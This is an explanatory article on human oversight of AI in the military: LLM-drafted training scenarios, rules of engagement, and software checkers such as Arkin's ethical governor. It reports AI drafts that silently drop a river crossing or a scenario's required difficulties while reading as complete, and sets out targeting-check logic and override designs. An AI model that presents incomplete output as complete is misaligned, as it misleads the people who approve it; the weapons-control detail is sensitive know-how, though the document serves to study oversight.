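# Human Oversight of AI-Generated Military Scenarios and Recommendations, and Keeping Autonomous Tools within Rules of Engagement

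## Scenarios, recommendations and rules of engagement

Human oversight of military artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements by which people check, limit or stop what AI produces for an armed force. Armed forces use or test AI to write fictional training scenarios, play the enemy in them, propose plans and rank targets in real operations and, in some weapons, act. They do this under rules of engagement (ROE), which are orders from a competent authority stating when, where, how and against whom they may use force. A recurring question is where human judgement enters if a machine writes the scenario or proposes the action.

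### How people write a training scenario

A training scenario is the fictional situation, forces, terrain, orders and events through which a unit or class trains. *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (Hans, Ustun and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small team at the US Army University builds one by hand. The team's leader is one of the paper's authors, so the account is first-hand.

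The writers start from the course's learning objectives, which determine the echelon (the level of command the students will play, such as a division), the tasks they must practise, such as a river crossing, and the kinds of unit they will command. The writers then fill out the friendly force two levels above and two levels below that echelon, and add its neighbours. Next they design an enemy whose actions will force the students to practise those tasks. TRADOC, the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, publishes doctrine on how to build such an opposing force. The writers look for terrain only after this, because it must suit the tasks, for example by having a suitable river to cross.

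Once they have chosen the terrain, they write the "road to war", a plausible chain of events leading up to the moment when the students take over. This can take several attempts, especially when a course links a deployment to a defence and then to an attack. Finally, they produce the documents. The main one is the operations order, the standard military document that gives subordinate units their tasks and the reasons for them. It is accompanied by map overlays, intelligence summaries and files for the simulation. During the exercise, the exercise control staff release injects, which are single scripted events or messages, such as a report of a destroyed bridge. They can also stop play.

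Each step depends on the one before, so a wrong early choice spoils good later work. Hans and colleagues give a small example, though they do not present it as a failure. They had a set of cooperating large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, write one section of a corps order for an exercise in which students act as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division, and they printed the result beside a human expert's version. In the expert's version, the division attacks, crosses a water obstacle and seizes its objectives. The generated version sends the division towards the same objectives but omits the crossing. Students working from it alone could easily have missed the hardest part of their division's task. The team had classed this section as one that software could write without human checking if its input was accurate. This is a single sample from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and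 newer models may well do better.

### Four uses of AI, and what an error does in each

In scenario writing, an error of this kind wastes training time or teaches the wrong lesson. Nobody is hurt at the time, and an instructor who notices the error can correct the order or halt the exercise.

AI can also play the opponent in a war game or judge who won. Errors are harder to spot here because nobody has a correct version to compare with. A simulated enemy that behaves strangely may be badly modelled or may be a useful surprise, and a staff that tests a real plan against a badly modelled enemy gains false confidence in the plan. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, see some training value in the surprises, provided that people supervise, but they also cite earlier research in which language models escalated conflicts in war games. Their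 catalogue of uses, which includes training material, simulated adversaries and decision support, is weak evidence of what armed forces do, because they compiled it by questioning Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, whose answers changed from one day to another.

A decision-support system analyses, ranks or recommends, while a person formally decides. It might offer several courses of action (candidate plans for achieving a mission) or a ranked list of targets. A bad recommendation does harm only if somebody accepts it, so safety depends on how well that person checks it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can weaken this safeguard.

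When the software acts, its errors take effect immediately. Marcinko's *Rules of Engagement as a Security Protocol* uses a common working definition of autonomous weapon systems as those that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once a human operator has activated them. The US directive on autonomy in weapons covers such systems. But a tool can break ROE without firing anything, since the rules can also cover jamming, attacks on computer networks and entry into another state's waters.

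These uses are not sharply distinct, because a model that can draft a fictional corps order can also draft a real one, and the two texts would look much the same.

### What rules of engagement are

According to legend, an American officer at Bunker Hill in 1775 told his men to hold their fire until they could see the whites of the enemy's eyes. The textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement* describes this order as an early example of rules of engagement (ROE), though too clear and too brief to qualify. Modern ROE run to many pages, and governments seldom release them. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, governments say that opponents could exploit a force's self-imposed limits. The best public guide to the form of ROE is therefore a model set. *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides one for any nation to use in training,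 war games or operations.

Rules of engagement (ROE) are based on law, policy and operational need. The law includes each nation's own statutes and the law of armed conflict, which is the treaties and custom that govern conduct in war. Policy matters because a government may want its forces to do less than the law allows. Operational need covers the mission, the threat and the available weapons. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* lists three purposes for ROE, which are to pass guidance on force from the President and Secretary of Defense down to deployed units, to control the transition from peacetime to combat, and to help planners. ROE matter most when a commander may be unable to reach higher headquarters. They put human judgement in writing in advance, which is part of why people now consider giving them to machines.

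The operations order and the commander, not the rules of engagement (ROE), assign missions and dictate tactics. ROE are also distinct from the law of armed conflict. They may narrow what that law permits but can never widen it. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Cole and colleagues explain that a commander may go further and forbid any attack in which civilian damage is foreseeable, or direct that certain targets be disabled rather than destroyed. An attack can therefore be lawful and still break the ROE. Because a badly drafted rule does not make an unlawful attack lawful, checking an action against the ROE alone does not settle its legality.

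The US standing rules of engagement, which the Secretary of Defense approves and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues, apply to US forces generally. Commanders at every level also write rules for their own missions, which must comply with their seniors' rules and with the law. Allies in the same operation may have different permissions. In Cole and colleagues' sample table for a four-nation naval force, two nations' ships may fire warning shots, one nation's may fire them only with permission from a higher authority, and one nation's may not fire them at all.

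### The form of a rule

Cole and colleagues arrange their rules as a numbered menu. Rules in the 20s concern force to accomplish the mission, those in the 30s targeting in armed conflict, those in the 50s where units may go. Within each series the options usually run from prohibition to broad permission, with blanks marked "SPECIFY" for the drafter to fill. Series 24, for instance, deals with disabling fire, meaning shots intended to impair a vessel's ability to manoeuvre without sinking it. Option A prohibits it, option B permits it to enforce particular instructions, and option C permits it outright. In a model order for enforcing United Nations sanctions at sea, the completed rule reads:

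> 24 B: Use of disabling fire to compel compliance with UNSCR XXXX is permitted.

"UNSCR XXXX" stands for a Security Council resolution. Under the line of amplification that follows, the commander of the whole operation retains the rule, so a ship's captain who reads "permitted" still may not fire until that commander gives specific approval. The approval can cover a single case or a stated period, area or mission. Under the handbook's approach, a commander who finds no rule on a subject must also assume that he has no authority to act, apart from self-defence and some exceptions for ordinary navigation and overflight.

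The list changes as the operation goes on. In the same worked example the operation's commander asks for two new permissions, one to use force against anybody who forcibly interferes with the mission and one to enter a neighbouring state's territorial sea to stop smugglers. Higher headquarters grants the first and refuses the second, because the UN Secretary-General has diplomatic action pending. Nothing the ships' sensors could detect would have revealed that reason. (The model reply also contains a slip: its opening paragraph authorises rule 20 C, which was already in force, while its list correctly gives 20 D. A staff officer would query it. Software that read only the first paragraph would miss the new permission.)

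### Self-defence, hostile act and hostile intent

Self-defence is partly outside this menu. Under the standing rules of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, US unit commanders always have the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Some other nations allow higher authority to restrict that right, and some do not treat self-defence as a matter for ROE.

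A hostile act is an attack or other use of force. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent one, and is much harder to establish. Cole and colleagues require signs of both capability and intention, and a reasonable belief, based on all the facts known at the time, that an attack is imminent. They list indicators such as aiming weapons, moving within weapon-release range, illuminating a ship with radar and ignoring warnings, but warn that no checklist can settle the matter. For example, they list radar illumination as a possible sign of hostile intent, but they also include illumination with fire-control radar among the steps a force may take to find out what someone else intends. Whether such an act is a threat depends on who does it and what came before.

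Once the appropriate authority has declared a force hostile, however, US forces may engage it without waiting for a hostile act or a show of hostile intent. The US Navy training text *Marine Corps Embassy Security Guards and other special security* reproduces this policy. The difficult question is then whether the object in view belongs to that force. ROE can require positive identification, meaning a set degree of certainty that an object is a lawful target, and can specify how to reach that certainty, whether by eye or by a combination of means such as thermal imaging, intercepted signals and flight path.

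### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of oversight rely heavily on two labels. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a supervising person stops it. If the person does nothing, the system acts only in the second case. However, each label covers a wide range of arrangements.

Hans and colleagues describe three possible roles for people in scenario writing: choosing among options that the software generates, approving or correcting a draft, or leaving the text entirely to the software. They use "in the loop" both for a human or expert who makes the creative choice with the machine's help and for one who checks a finished product. These roles differ because somebody who picks from a set of options has at least seen the alternatives, while somebody who approves a draft may never learn what the software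 left out.

The time people have to decide also varies. A scenario writer can spend several days comparing a draft with the learning objectives, while a ship's watch officer may have seconds to judge an approaching aircraft. Both are "in the loop" if the system waits for their answer. A supervisor "on the loop" with ten minutes and clear information may exercise more judgement than an approver with ten seconds and a coloured symbol on a screen.

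The labels also leave out authority. Suppose software on a ship recommends disabling fire under rule 24 B and the captain approves. A human was in the loop, but it was the wrong person, because the operation's commander had retained the authority to approve use of that rule. The commander could instead have approved disabling fire in advance for a given area and week, so that the decisive human judgement came before any particular vessel was in sight. A proper description of an arrangement has to include who decides, what that person can see, how long they have, and whether they have the authority to make the decision.

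### Four views on where the human belongs

Some want a qualified person to approve every AI-written product before anyone uses it for training or planning. Others would encode the rules of engagement in software that checks each proposed action and blocks any that breaks them. A third view, closer to ordinary military command, is that a commander should set limits on place, time, target and method, and let the tool act within them without further approval. The strictest view is that a person must decide on every use of force, based on the particular target and its circumstances.

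## The case for expert approval of every AI-written product

People who want expert approval treat everything the software writes as a draft. A qualified person picks from it, corrects it or throws it out, and nothing reaches students or planners until that person releases it. Corson and Kuemmerlein (2026), two US Army majors who run a large training exercise, write in *Artificial Intelligence*, "AI outputs are drafts. Humans remain the release authority."

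The best argument for having an expert approve every AI-written product is that experts know things the model does not. An instructor knows why this class needs a river crossing, what went wrong with last year's version and which exercise comes next. Much of that never gets written down, so a model cannot use it.

*Exploring Large Language Models for Collaborative Scenario Development in Simulation-Based Military Training* (van Oijen, Bellucci and Amghane, 2025) reports that instructors and developers in the Netherlands took days and sometimes weeks to build a new scenario from scratch. If software can produce a rough version quickly, an instructor can reject several drafts and still save time, as long as reading a draft properly takes less time than writing one.

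Expert approval also matters because an order goes out in somebody's name, and that person is responsible for it. If the order is wrong, a superior can ask them why and can retrain or replace them, which nobody can usefully do with a language model.

The case for expert approval assumes that the approver notices what is wrong. Experiments on reviewers test that assumption better than the projects described here, which mostly show who approves the products and what the software gives that person.

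### Green, orange and purple blocks

Hans and colleagues, from the University of Southern California and the US Army University, give the most detailed plan for dividing scenario writing between people and software. They represent human writers' existing process, in which each step depends on earlier ones, as a graph. The nodes are blocks of information covering the backstory, the learning objectives, the terrain and its obstacles, the grouping of forces, each side's objectives, the purpose of each unit, the planned responses to particular triggers, and the units' positions over time. The links show which blocks a writer needs before starting another. Each paragraph of the operations order traces back to certain blocks.

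A colour marks which of their three roles for people applies to each block:

- **Green:** no human check, on condition that the blocks feeding it are accurate. Most of this is reformatting or standard military phrasing.
- **Orange:** an expert verifies the draft, because the reasoning is harder.
- **Purple:** a person picks from the software's options, because the choice is subjective or creative.

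The framework does not send every product to an expert, since green blocks pass without expert review. That is a reasonable way to ration expert time, but it depends on assigning the colours correctly.

The software that fills the blocks consists of several language-model agents, which are copies of a model with different instructions and tools. A central "orchestrator" runs the job by alternating between writing a short piece of reasoning and taking an action, such as sending a question to a "helper" agent. It uses the answer in its next step. Each helper covers one block, retrieving passages from that block's documents and answering only from those passages.

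The terrain helper works differently, drawing a simplified map for each question that shows only the relevant units, obstacles and routes. It does this because the models confused directions and misread layouts when the team first tried describing maps in words. Sending the complete map as an image did not work well either, since a large, detailed picture contains too much irrelevant information.

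### From a unit's task to its position

Hans and colleagues classify unit positions over time as an orange block. The system predicts where a unit will be on a given day in four steps.

1. The orchestrator asks one helper for the unit's tasks and retrieves its last known location. It asks another whether any planned trigger applies, such as an event that would speed up the unit's advance.
2. From these answers it infers where the unit should end up after a set period.
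3. The terrain helper supplies a simplified map and the orchestrator selects a route. This need not be the shortest, because the shortest may run through ground that suits an ambush.
4. The terrain helper divides the route into waypoints. The orchestrator estimates how far along them the unit will have got, for example on the third day of a five-day move, and reads off the coordinates.

The orchestrator can repeat a query if a result looks inconsistent. This is useful, but the team ran its experiments on a single model, GPT-4o, so the check has the same weaknesses as the work it checks. The expert provides the independent check by reviewing the predicted positions and approving or correcting them. Hans and colleagues consider these outputs easy to verify. That seems right for gross errors, such as a tank brigade placed in a lake, but a position only a day's movement too far forward would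 be harder to catch.

### One section of an order, written twice

The orchestrator then uses the units' predicted positions to write the scheme of movement and manoeuvre, the section of the order that tells each unit where to go and how its moves fit with the others'. It also draws on the units' tasks, the triggers and the map information. The generated version of this section left out the river crossing. Hans and colleagues colour the section green, though they also call it one of the hardest in that class. The expert's version comes from PACIFIC PUGILIST, an exercise about attacking.

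Both versions use phase lines, named lines on the map used to time and coordinate movement. In the expert's text, the corps attacks eastward and the lines come in alphabetical order: APPLE, BANANA, CHERRY, DATE, FIG, GRAPE. A "wet gap crossing" takes a force across a river or similar water obstacle. In a "forward passage of lines", one force moves through another's positions to continue the attack.

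| Formation | Generated text | Expert's text |
|---|---|---|
| 25th Infantry Division (the students' division) | Advances to positions west of APPLE, "facilitating" the seizure of Objectives BRONCOS and SEAHAWKS | Is the main effort. Attacks from APPLE to BANANA, makes a wet gap crossing, attacks on to DATE, seizes BRONCOS and SEAHAWKS, then sets up two lanes for the armoured division |
| British 3rd Division | Moves to attack positions along FIG and prepares to reinforce | Attacks from BANANA to DATE, seizes Objective JAGUARS and sets up a third lane |
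| 1st Armored Division | Starts moving towards its routes, ready to stop enemy thrusts | Starts moving about day 16, for a forward passage of lines about day 18 |
| Corps deep operations (strikes far ahead of the front) | Shift slowly eastward | Shift eastward in stages, each tied to a numbered decision point |

The generated version has other faults besides the missing crossing. The 25th Infantry Division stops roughly where its attack begins in the expert's version. The text still mentions the division's two objectives but includes no order to take them. It omits Objective JAGUARS and the British attack that captures it. It also places the British division at FIG. In the expert's version, FIG is beyond DATE, the furthest line the corps attacks, and on the edge of the area the corps is striking by the end.

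This plan leaves the students' division without its main tasks. A different plan is not necessarily a mistake, since a corps could fight this battle in more than one way.

It would also be easy to approve in a hurry, because the prose is fluent and most of the names match the expert's version, including the lanes, the routes, the assembly areas and two of the three objectives. To find the faults, the approver has to look beyond the names and ask what the exercise is supposed to make the students do.

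Hans and colleagues do not print the inputs to this section, so the source of the errors is uncertain. If the predicted positions were already wrong, the condition for a green block did not hold, and an expert should have caught the problem one step earlier. If the inputs were right, the software lost the crossing while writing, and the section should not have been green. Either way, somebody needed to read the finished order. For JAGUARS, one clue is that the paper's sample of a simplified map shows the British division and that objective, so the terrain helper could evidently draw on it.

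The paper claims "particularly strong performance" on this kind of section but gives no error count, reviewing time or trainee results, so readers can judge the claim only from the two texts. This is thin evidence that the system works, which is a rather good argument for having an expert read the final product.

### Helicopter pilots and a Dutch scenario assistant

At the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, van Oijen and colleagues built a system that keeps a person involved throughout. It addresses an old problem. Instructors know what they want to teach and programmers know how to build it in the simulator, but the two groups misunderstand each other. A language model helps with three phases of the work, and the instructor can question and change its output in each.

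In the first phase, the model acts as a subject expert and proposes a training design that sets out who will practise what and under which conditions. It draws on the air force's qualification profiles, which list the missions, tasks and complicating factors for each kind of pilot. In the second phase, it turns the design into a conceptual scenario with a place, time, weather and actors. In the third, it writes a machine-readable file, which a converter loads into the Virtual Battlespace simulator.

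The case study involves a Chinook transport pilot who needs practice at landing zones. A user asked for two designs of different difficulty, then had them adjusted to a night mission in mountainous desert with possible threats. The harder design had a confined landing zone in a valley, with rocks and ridges within 50 metres. It also included a satellite navigation failure and a ground team that marked the landing zone late or incompletely. The user asked for a scenario based on that design and then moved it to a village near Kandahar.

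In the AI-generated scenario, the landing zone is an open field among flatlands and low hills. The scenario includes the dust, wind and enemy fire but omits the navigation failure and the poor marking. A pilot who flew it would get an easier exercise than the instructor had chosen.

Some of this follows from the user's request to move the location. The designers had foreseen the risk and instructed the system to warn the user when a change conflicts with earlier output. They mention no warning in this case and present the scenario as consistent and complete. Elsewhere in the paper, they admit that it was difficult to keep later phases consistent with earlier ones, and say that having the model criticise its own output helped but took longer.

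As with the American order, the software left out the difficult part and kept the setting. In both cases, the best way to catch the omission was to compare the draft with the training aim. An approver who sees only the draft is judging whether it reads well, so the approval step for scenarios should show the training design next to the draft and list each required difficulty.

A second example put the Chinook pilot and an Apache attack-helicopter pilot in a medical evacuation, each with tasks to practise. Van Oijen and colleagues evaluated these examples through what they call an initial qualitative analysis. They conclude that language models make the process more efficient and effective, but they did not time it against the old method, count errors or report trainee results. They also left out storylines and events, the parts of a scenario that keep changing once play begins.

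### Practice at two US Army schools

Corson and Kuemmerlein describe Operation Sluss-Tiller, the final exercise of the Army's civil affairs course, which trains soldiers to work with civilian populations and authorities. When the exercise changed from counterinsurgency to large-scale combat, two people had to rewrite more than 2,000 pages of material, and they used AI to do it.

One of the software's jobs there is to check what people write, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The staff load the orders, character histories, area studies and list of events into a language model and ask it what a change would disrupt. For example, they might ask which meetings on day 4 can no longer happen if the enemy assassinates somebody on day 3. This seems a sensible use, because a false alarm wastes only a few minutes and a person still decides what to change. A missed conflict is worse, since staff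 who trust the checker may stop looking for conflicts themselves.

The model also drafts emails from a fire chief, news articles, social media posts and survey data. The scenario managers control the prompts and release the results. The article does not describe a separate reviewer, so the person who requested a text may well be the one who approves it. It also does not report hours saved, errors caught or student results. The authors are responsible for the exercise, and their account is best read as a report from enthusiastic users.

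Instructors at the Command and General Staff College went further and had AI play a whole corps headquarters. Thad Weist, who teaches tactics there, describes the trial in *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). For two weeks, 61 students acted as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division, and their tasks included a wet gap crossing. The cell that played their superiors was a single Medical Service officer with little experience of targeting or planning intelligence collection.

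The software drew on doctrine, the corps order and the students' briefing slides to produce enemy updates, damage assessments and new demands on the division. When the staff simulated a neighbouring division falling 12 hours behind, the software generated two new intelligence questions about the gap between the two formations. The staff also fed the software's summaries back into it for reference, and by the third day it was forecasting enemy moves five days ahead.

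Weist counts it as a success that an officer without the relevant expertise could issue guidance on fires and intelligence. For anyone who wants expert approval, this is a problem, because the human involved was not an expert on those subjects and the article names nobody else who had to approve the output. Feeding summaries back into the tool makes the problem worse, because a mistake in an early summary becomes source material for later ones.

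Intelligence and executive summaries also grew longer, from rarely more than three pages to an average of 20. The added length may be useful, but someone has to read the extra 17 pages. Weist warns that such exercises can turn out "voluminous but shallow products" and that officers under time pressure may accept them uncritically. Page length and class size are nearly the only measurements he gives, with no error count and no comparison of what students learned.

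### NATO's exercise scripts

NATO has the same shortage of writers on a larger scale. For the exercise STEADFAST DUEL in 2025, three staff members from NATO Space COE and one outside specialist spent 22 June to 4 July at a scripting workshop in Norway, preparing just one part of the script, the enemy's actions in space.

NATO now wants AI to take over some of this. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *AI in Audacious Training* (2026), a project page from March, the Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger took charge of the project in January, while the command's headquarters kept oversight. The plan was to test an early working version during STEADFAST DUEL 2026 in October.

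The tools run on the NATO version of the Maven Smart System, a data and command platform. One drafts a storyline and a set of injects, which planners edit and reuse. Another proposes enemy responses during play. In a second page under the same title, from May, NATO Allied Command Transformation assigns review, editing and approval to exercise staff, but says the procedure still needed refining. By then, a small team had tried an AI agent during the unscripted part of another exercise, LOYAL LEDA 2026. The command says the trial helped identify constraints but does not list them.

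In September 2026, multinational staff used an AI-enabled environment at a scripting event to develop and coordinate exercise material. The public account is one sentence in Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, a commentary mainly about fictional reports leaking into live systems. It does not identify an approver or include any measurements.

According to the May page, NATO intends to measure the time needed to build a script, the number of versions planners can produce, response times, staff workload and how much material can be reused. These all reward speed or volume. Experts will also judge the quality of events and the credibility of the enemy, which is better, but the list doesn't include a count of errors the approver missed. A tool could do well on all the listed numbers even if river crossings were missing.

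In *NATO Wants More AI to Streamline Training, Simulation* (Magnuson, 2026), Major General Ruprecht von Butler, the centre's commander, says that assessing a large exercise afterwards takes 200 to 250 people, and he thinks AI could bring that down to 20 or 30. He describes the current use of AI as "at a baby stage" and says that assessment still needs human judgement. But his superiors have told him to cut the number of people who prepare exercises as well, and he wants no system that needs more staff. If the software writes more and a much smaller team reads it, each product will get less attention unless the tools also make checking faster, and nobody at NATO has yet published evidence that they do.

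### Text written during play

Approval before release works best for documents that can wait, such as an operations order. It works less well for a simulated mayor's reply to a student, which has to arrive while the answer still matters to the student.

*Designing A Generative AI Platform For Tactical Training Of Junior Officers* proposes AI-run decision games. The software would build scenarios from structured files on known threats and check them against official threat descriptions, and human reviewers would examine new threat developments for consistency. During the game, one AI agent would referee and another would play the enemy, so the only human in the loop would be the trainee, the person least able to spot a wrong answer.

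Here people approve the inputs in advance and can inspect the logs afterwards, but nobody approves each product. Strict expert approval would require an instructor to release every message, which would use up the time the software was meant to save. The looser arrangement may be good enough for a practice game, particularly if an instructor goes through the log with the trainee, but it is hard to defend for anything that resembles a real plan.

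### AI-written code

The Pentagon has a version of the approval rule for software. An instruction from its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, took effect on 8 September 2026 and treats AI-generated code as "unverified input", according to the trade publication MeriTalk. A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that matters for security or safety. Developers must give AI-generated code the same or similar review and security testing as human-written code, and they remain fully accountable for it. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. MeriTalk gives no results from the rule, and any results would be early.

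A team can test code before anyone relies on it, but there is no equivalent test for an operations order. A list of required training tasks would be a start.

The Pentagon also uses a different test for where a person must review AI output. Hans and colleagues sort products by how hard they are for software to write, while the Pentagon's instruction requires review of the functions where a mistake would do the most damage. The second approach would have served the scenario writers better. The scheme of manoeuvre counted as safe to automate because it mostly restates other material, yet omitting one sentence could leave a class without the task it came to practise. Software that checks proposed actions against rules of engagement would presumably count as safety-critical under the instruction, so a person would have to approve any AI-written change to it before the change took effect.

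## The case for writing rules of engagement into software

An expert reviewing a machine's work may miss a fault, and cannot approve anything after losing contact with the machine. Some engineers therefore want machines that cannot act outside their ROE, even when unsupervised. They would place a constraint checker between the decision and the action. This software blocks any proposed action that breaks an encoded rule. People still exercise judgement, but beforehand, when they write and approve the rules.

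Software applies the current rules to the thousandth action exactly as it did to the first, whereas a sentry may be tired or frightened, or may remember last week's rules instead of this morning's. Software can also store the sensor data, the rules it tested and the result, so an investigator can later reconstruct why a weapon fired. Few people can do that reliably from memory after a fight. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), hoped that robots would go beyond consistency and "perhaps act more humanely than humans do under highly stressful conditions".

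The checker can be a short program that a lawyer and a programmer read through together, even if the system that proposes actions is a neural network that nobody can fully inspect. In *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) consider broad AI reasoning too unpredictable for the highest level of control over a robot's mission. They argue that well-structured orders can give a commander confidence that a distant robot will follow its instructions and prohibitions, even when communications fail.

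Consistency helps only if the rule is right. A mistake in an encoded rule affects every machine that loads it, so it can endanger more people than a single soldier who misreads an order.

### One rule and three vessels

The following example is invented. An uncrewed patrol boat helps to enforce sanctions at sea. Its ROE allow disabling fire under limits that a programmer has reduced to four inputs:

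- **A**: whether the vessel is inside the patrol area.
- **p**: the probability, according to the boat's recognition software, that this is a vessel on the list of sanctions breakers.
- **d**: the distance in kilometres to the nearest protected site, such as a hospital ship, after subtracting any possible error in the measured positions.
- **H**: whether the operation's commander has approved disabling fire for this area, and the approval is still in force.

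The checker then applies three lines:

- Refuse if A is false, or d is below 2, or p is below 0.70.
- Permit if A is true, d is at least 2, p is at least 0.95 and H is true.
- Refer to a human in every other case.

| | Vessel 1 | Vessel 2 | Vessel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the area (A) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Identification (p) | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Measured distance, and possible error | 6.4 km, 0.4 km | 2.3 km, 0.4 km | 6.4 km, 0.4 km |
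| Distance used (d) | 6.0 km | 1.9 km | 6.0 km |
| Approval in force (H) | Yes | Yes | No, it expired 20 minutes ago |
| Answer | Permit | Refuse | Refer |

Vessel 2 would pass if the programmer had forgotten the measurement error. The commander's approval makes no difference for Vessel 2, because the line for refusals does not mention approval. The boat could physically fire on Vessel 3, but it no longer has the authority. The question has to go to the commander who kept that authority, because an operator at the nearest console cannot renew it. The boat holds its fire until the commander answers.

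Nobody approves the particular shot at vessel 1. People make their decisions earlier, when they approve the area and set the numbers. If the software's probabilities are accurate, about one in twenty vessels that score exactly 0.95 are not on the list. The commander and the lawyers, rather than the programmer, should decide whether that error rate is tolerable for a shot at a rudder.

### Arkin's ethical governor

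Arkin, who worked at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed his project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. The best-known result is the "ethical governor", named after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine running within safe bounds. It sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out, and provides a second check on any lethal action.

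The governor stores each rule as a small record. One field marks the rule as a prohibition or an obligation. Others give its origin, a plain-language description and whether it is active for this mission. The last holds a logical expression for the software to test. One example prohibits attacks near cultural property:

> TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If both parts are true, the robot may not fire. The laws of war stay in a long-term store, which nobody can alter without two-key permission. The mission's ROE go into a short-term store that changes with the orders.

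A proposed attack passes through these steps:

1. The procedure runs only while the robot has authorisation for lethal force, military necessity exists and somebody has assumed responsibility.
2. The perception system assigns the target to a class, such as combatant, with a degree of certainty. The governor compares this with a threshold that people set before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the robot does not attack, though it could manoeuvre for a better look.
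3. The governor tests every active prohibition. A single one that applies blocks the attack.
4. It tests the active obligations. At least one must apply.
5. A collateral damage estimator chooses the weapon and the position from which to release it, or finds no acceptable choice.
6. If the attack fails any test, the governor suppresses it. In the prototype, the robot then simply resumes its mission. The robot's planning software and the operator receive notice of the rules that stood in the way.

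Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula. Write c for the certainty, τ for the threshold, F₁ to Fₘ for the prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ for the obligations. The robot may go on to step 5 only if

> c ≥ τ, and none of F₁ … Fₘ is true, and at least one of O₁ … Oₙ is true.

The demand for an obligation is unusual because a permission in ROE ordinarily leaves the commander free to hold fire. The governor cannot represent a permission without an obligation, so a programmer has to rewrite "may fire" as "must fire if these conditions hold", or the robot will never fire under that rule. Leaving the permission as it is would be safe, but rewriting it removes discretion that the original rule was meant to leave the commander.

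The collateral damage step begins with the weapon most likely to be effective. The software takes the release positions from which that weapon would neutralise the target, discards any that break a prohibition, estimates the "carnage" from each of the rest and keeps the lowest figure. If that figure is too high for the target's military importance, or if no position is allowed, it tries a less effective weapon, and so on until none are left. Because the search stops at the first weapon with an acceptable result, it can miss a smaller one that would also neutralise the target and hurt fewer people. A programmer could fix this by making the software compare all the weapons before choosing. Deciding how much carnage a given target justifies is harder, since the algorithm takes that judgement as an input.

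A person can also override the governor. The field that makes a rule active records operator overrides, so an operator lifts a restriction by changing the status of a particular rule. This is better than a general "fire anyway" button because the operator has to identify the rule they are setting aside. Still, making overrides too easy would reduce the governor's restrictions to advice, while ruling them out would force soldiers to accept its mistakes. Arkin recommended other safeguards alongside it, including a mechanism to tell operators who bears responsibility for using the system and simulated emotions that would change a robot's behaviour after an unethical act.

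The team built its prototype in MissionLab, a program for specifying and simulating robot missions. The rules ran as software, unlike those in many similar proposals. But the design assumes that sensors will eventually be able to tell combatants from civilians and report reliably how certain they are, which the simulation cannot establish. Communications of the ACM doubted whether the Defense Department would ever use the system.

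The project also included an online survey, which closed in October 2007. Of the respondents, 66% wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers, and 59% thought an autonomous robot should have a right to refuse an order it found unethical. Military respondents and policymakers were more likely than the public or roboticists to want the same standards for both. But 56% found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take human life in open warfare or covert operations, so people may favour strict rules for such a robot without wanting anybody to deploy it. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the figures are weak evidence of what other people think.

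### Rules for shooting down a missile

The argument from speed is clearest in missile defence. Sanders (2009), a US Navy officer, says in his Naval Postgraduate School master's thesis, *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, that humans cannot feasibly take part in the decision except to override it. He points out that a defence can stop 99% of incoming missiles and still fail, because one warhead may be enough for the attacker.

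His design adds an ROE unit to the battle manager, the software that connects sensors, commanders and interceptors. An engagement runs as follows:

1. An infrared sensor detects the heat of a launch, and an interface passes the data to the ROE unit.
2. The unit looks up the object in an ontology, a structured description of the things in a field and the relations between them. This links the heat signature to a type of missile and a country, and an available interceptor to the platform that carries it.
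3. An expert system, meaning a program that draws conclusions from stored if-then rules, applies the ROE.
4. The unit answers "shoot", "don't shoot" or "wait".
5. The battle manager carries out the answer, while an operator watches on a screen.

Sanders drafted ten policies for step 3. They include shooting if:

- three sources provide data on the intercept, or two do and an authorised operator overrides the shortage
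- the engagement would take place a set distance outside foreign airspace other than the enemy's, for example 300 miles
- the system's stored knowledge is no more than ten days old
- the calculated chance of success is at least 80%
- higher leadership does not override the system.

The ten-day limit is a good example of what software does well. An operator facing an incoming missile is unlikely to check how old the list of enemy weapons is, but a program can do so every time.

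The two overrides work in opposite directions. An operator can accept two sources, which lets the system fire on less evidence than the normal rule requires, while a senior leader can stop it from firing. If the leader doesn't respond or can't be reached, the system treats that as consent. Recording both overrides only as "human override available" would hide this difference.

The rules also changed when Sanders converted them for the expert system. His policy on moving objects calls for tracking data on missiles "identified as a threat", but the sample rule he derived from it omits the threat requirement. Its only condition is that coordinates, time, speed and weapon type exist, and its action is "Shoot". Sanders describes the policies as constraints, which suggests that he wanted all of them to hold together, and another policy does require a threat. But the sample rule does not refer to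 the other policies, so an expert system that treated it as sufficient could fire at any missile it tracked well, including a friendly one.

The omission resembles the missing river crossing in the corps order, except that here a person made it.

Sanders did not build or test the unit, and he says further research must determine whether anyone could reasonably develop it. He leaves open how the system would find and resolve conflicts between its own rules. He also repeats two objections that the computer scientist David Parnas made in 1985 to an earlier missile defence programme: developers cannot test such software under realistic conditions, and an engagement is too short for people to intervene or repair a fault. Both objections apply to an ROE unit. Automation is attractive because an attack leaves so little time to act, but this also prevents anyone from correcting a bad rule during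 the attack.

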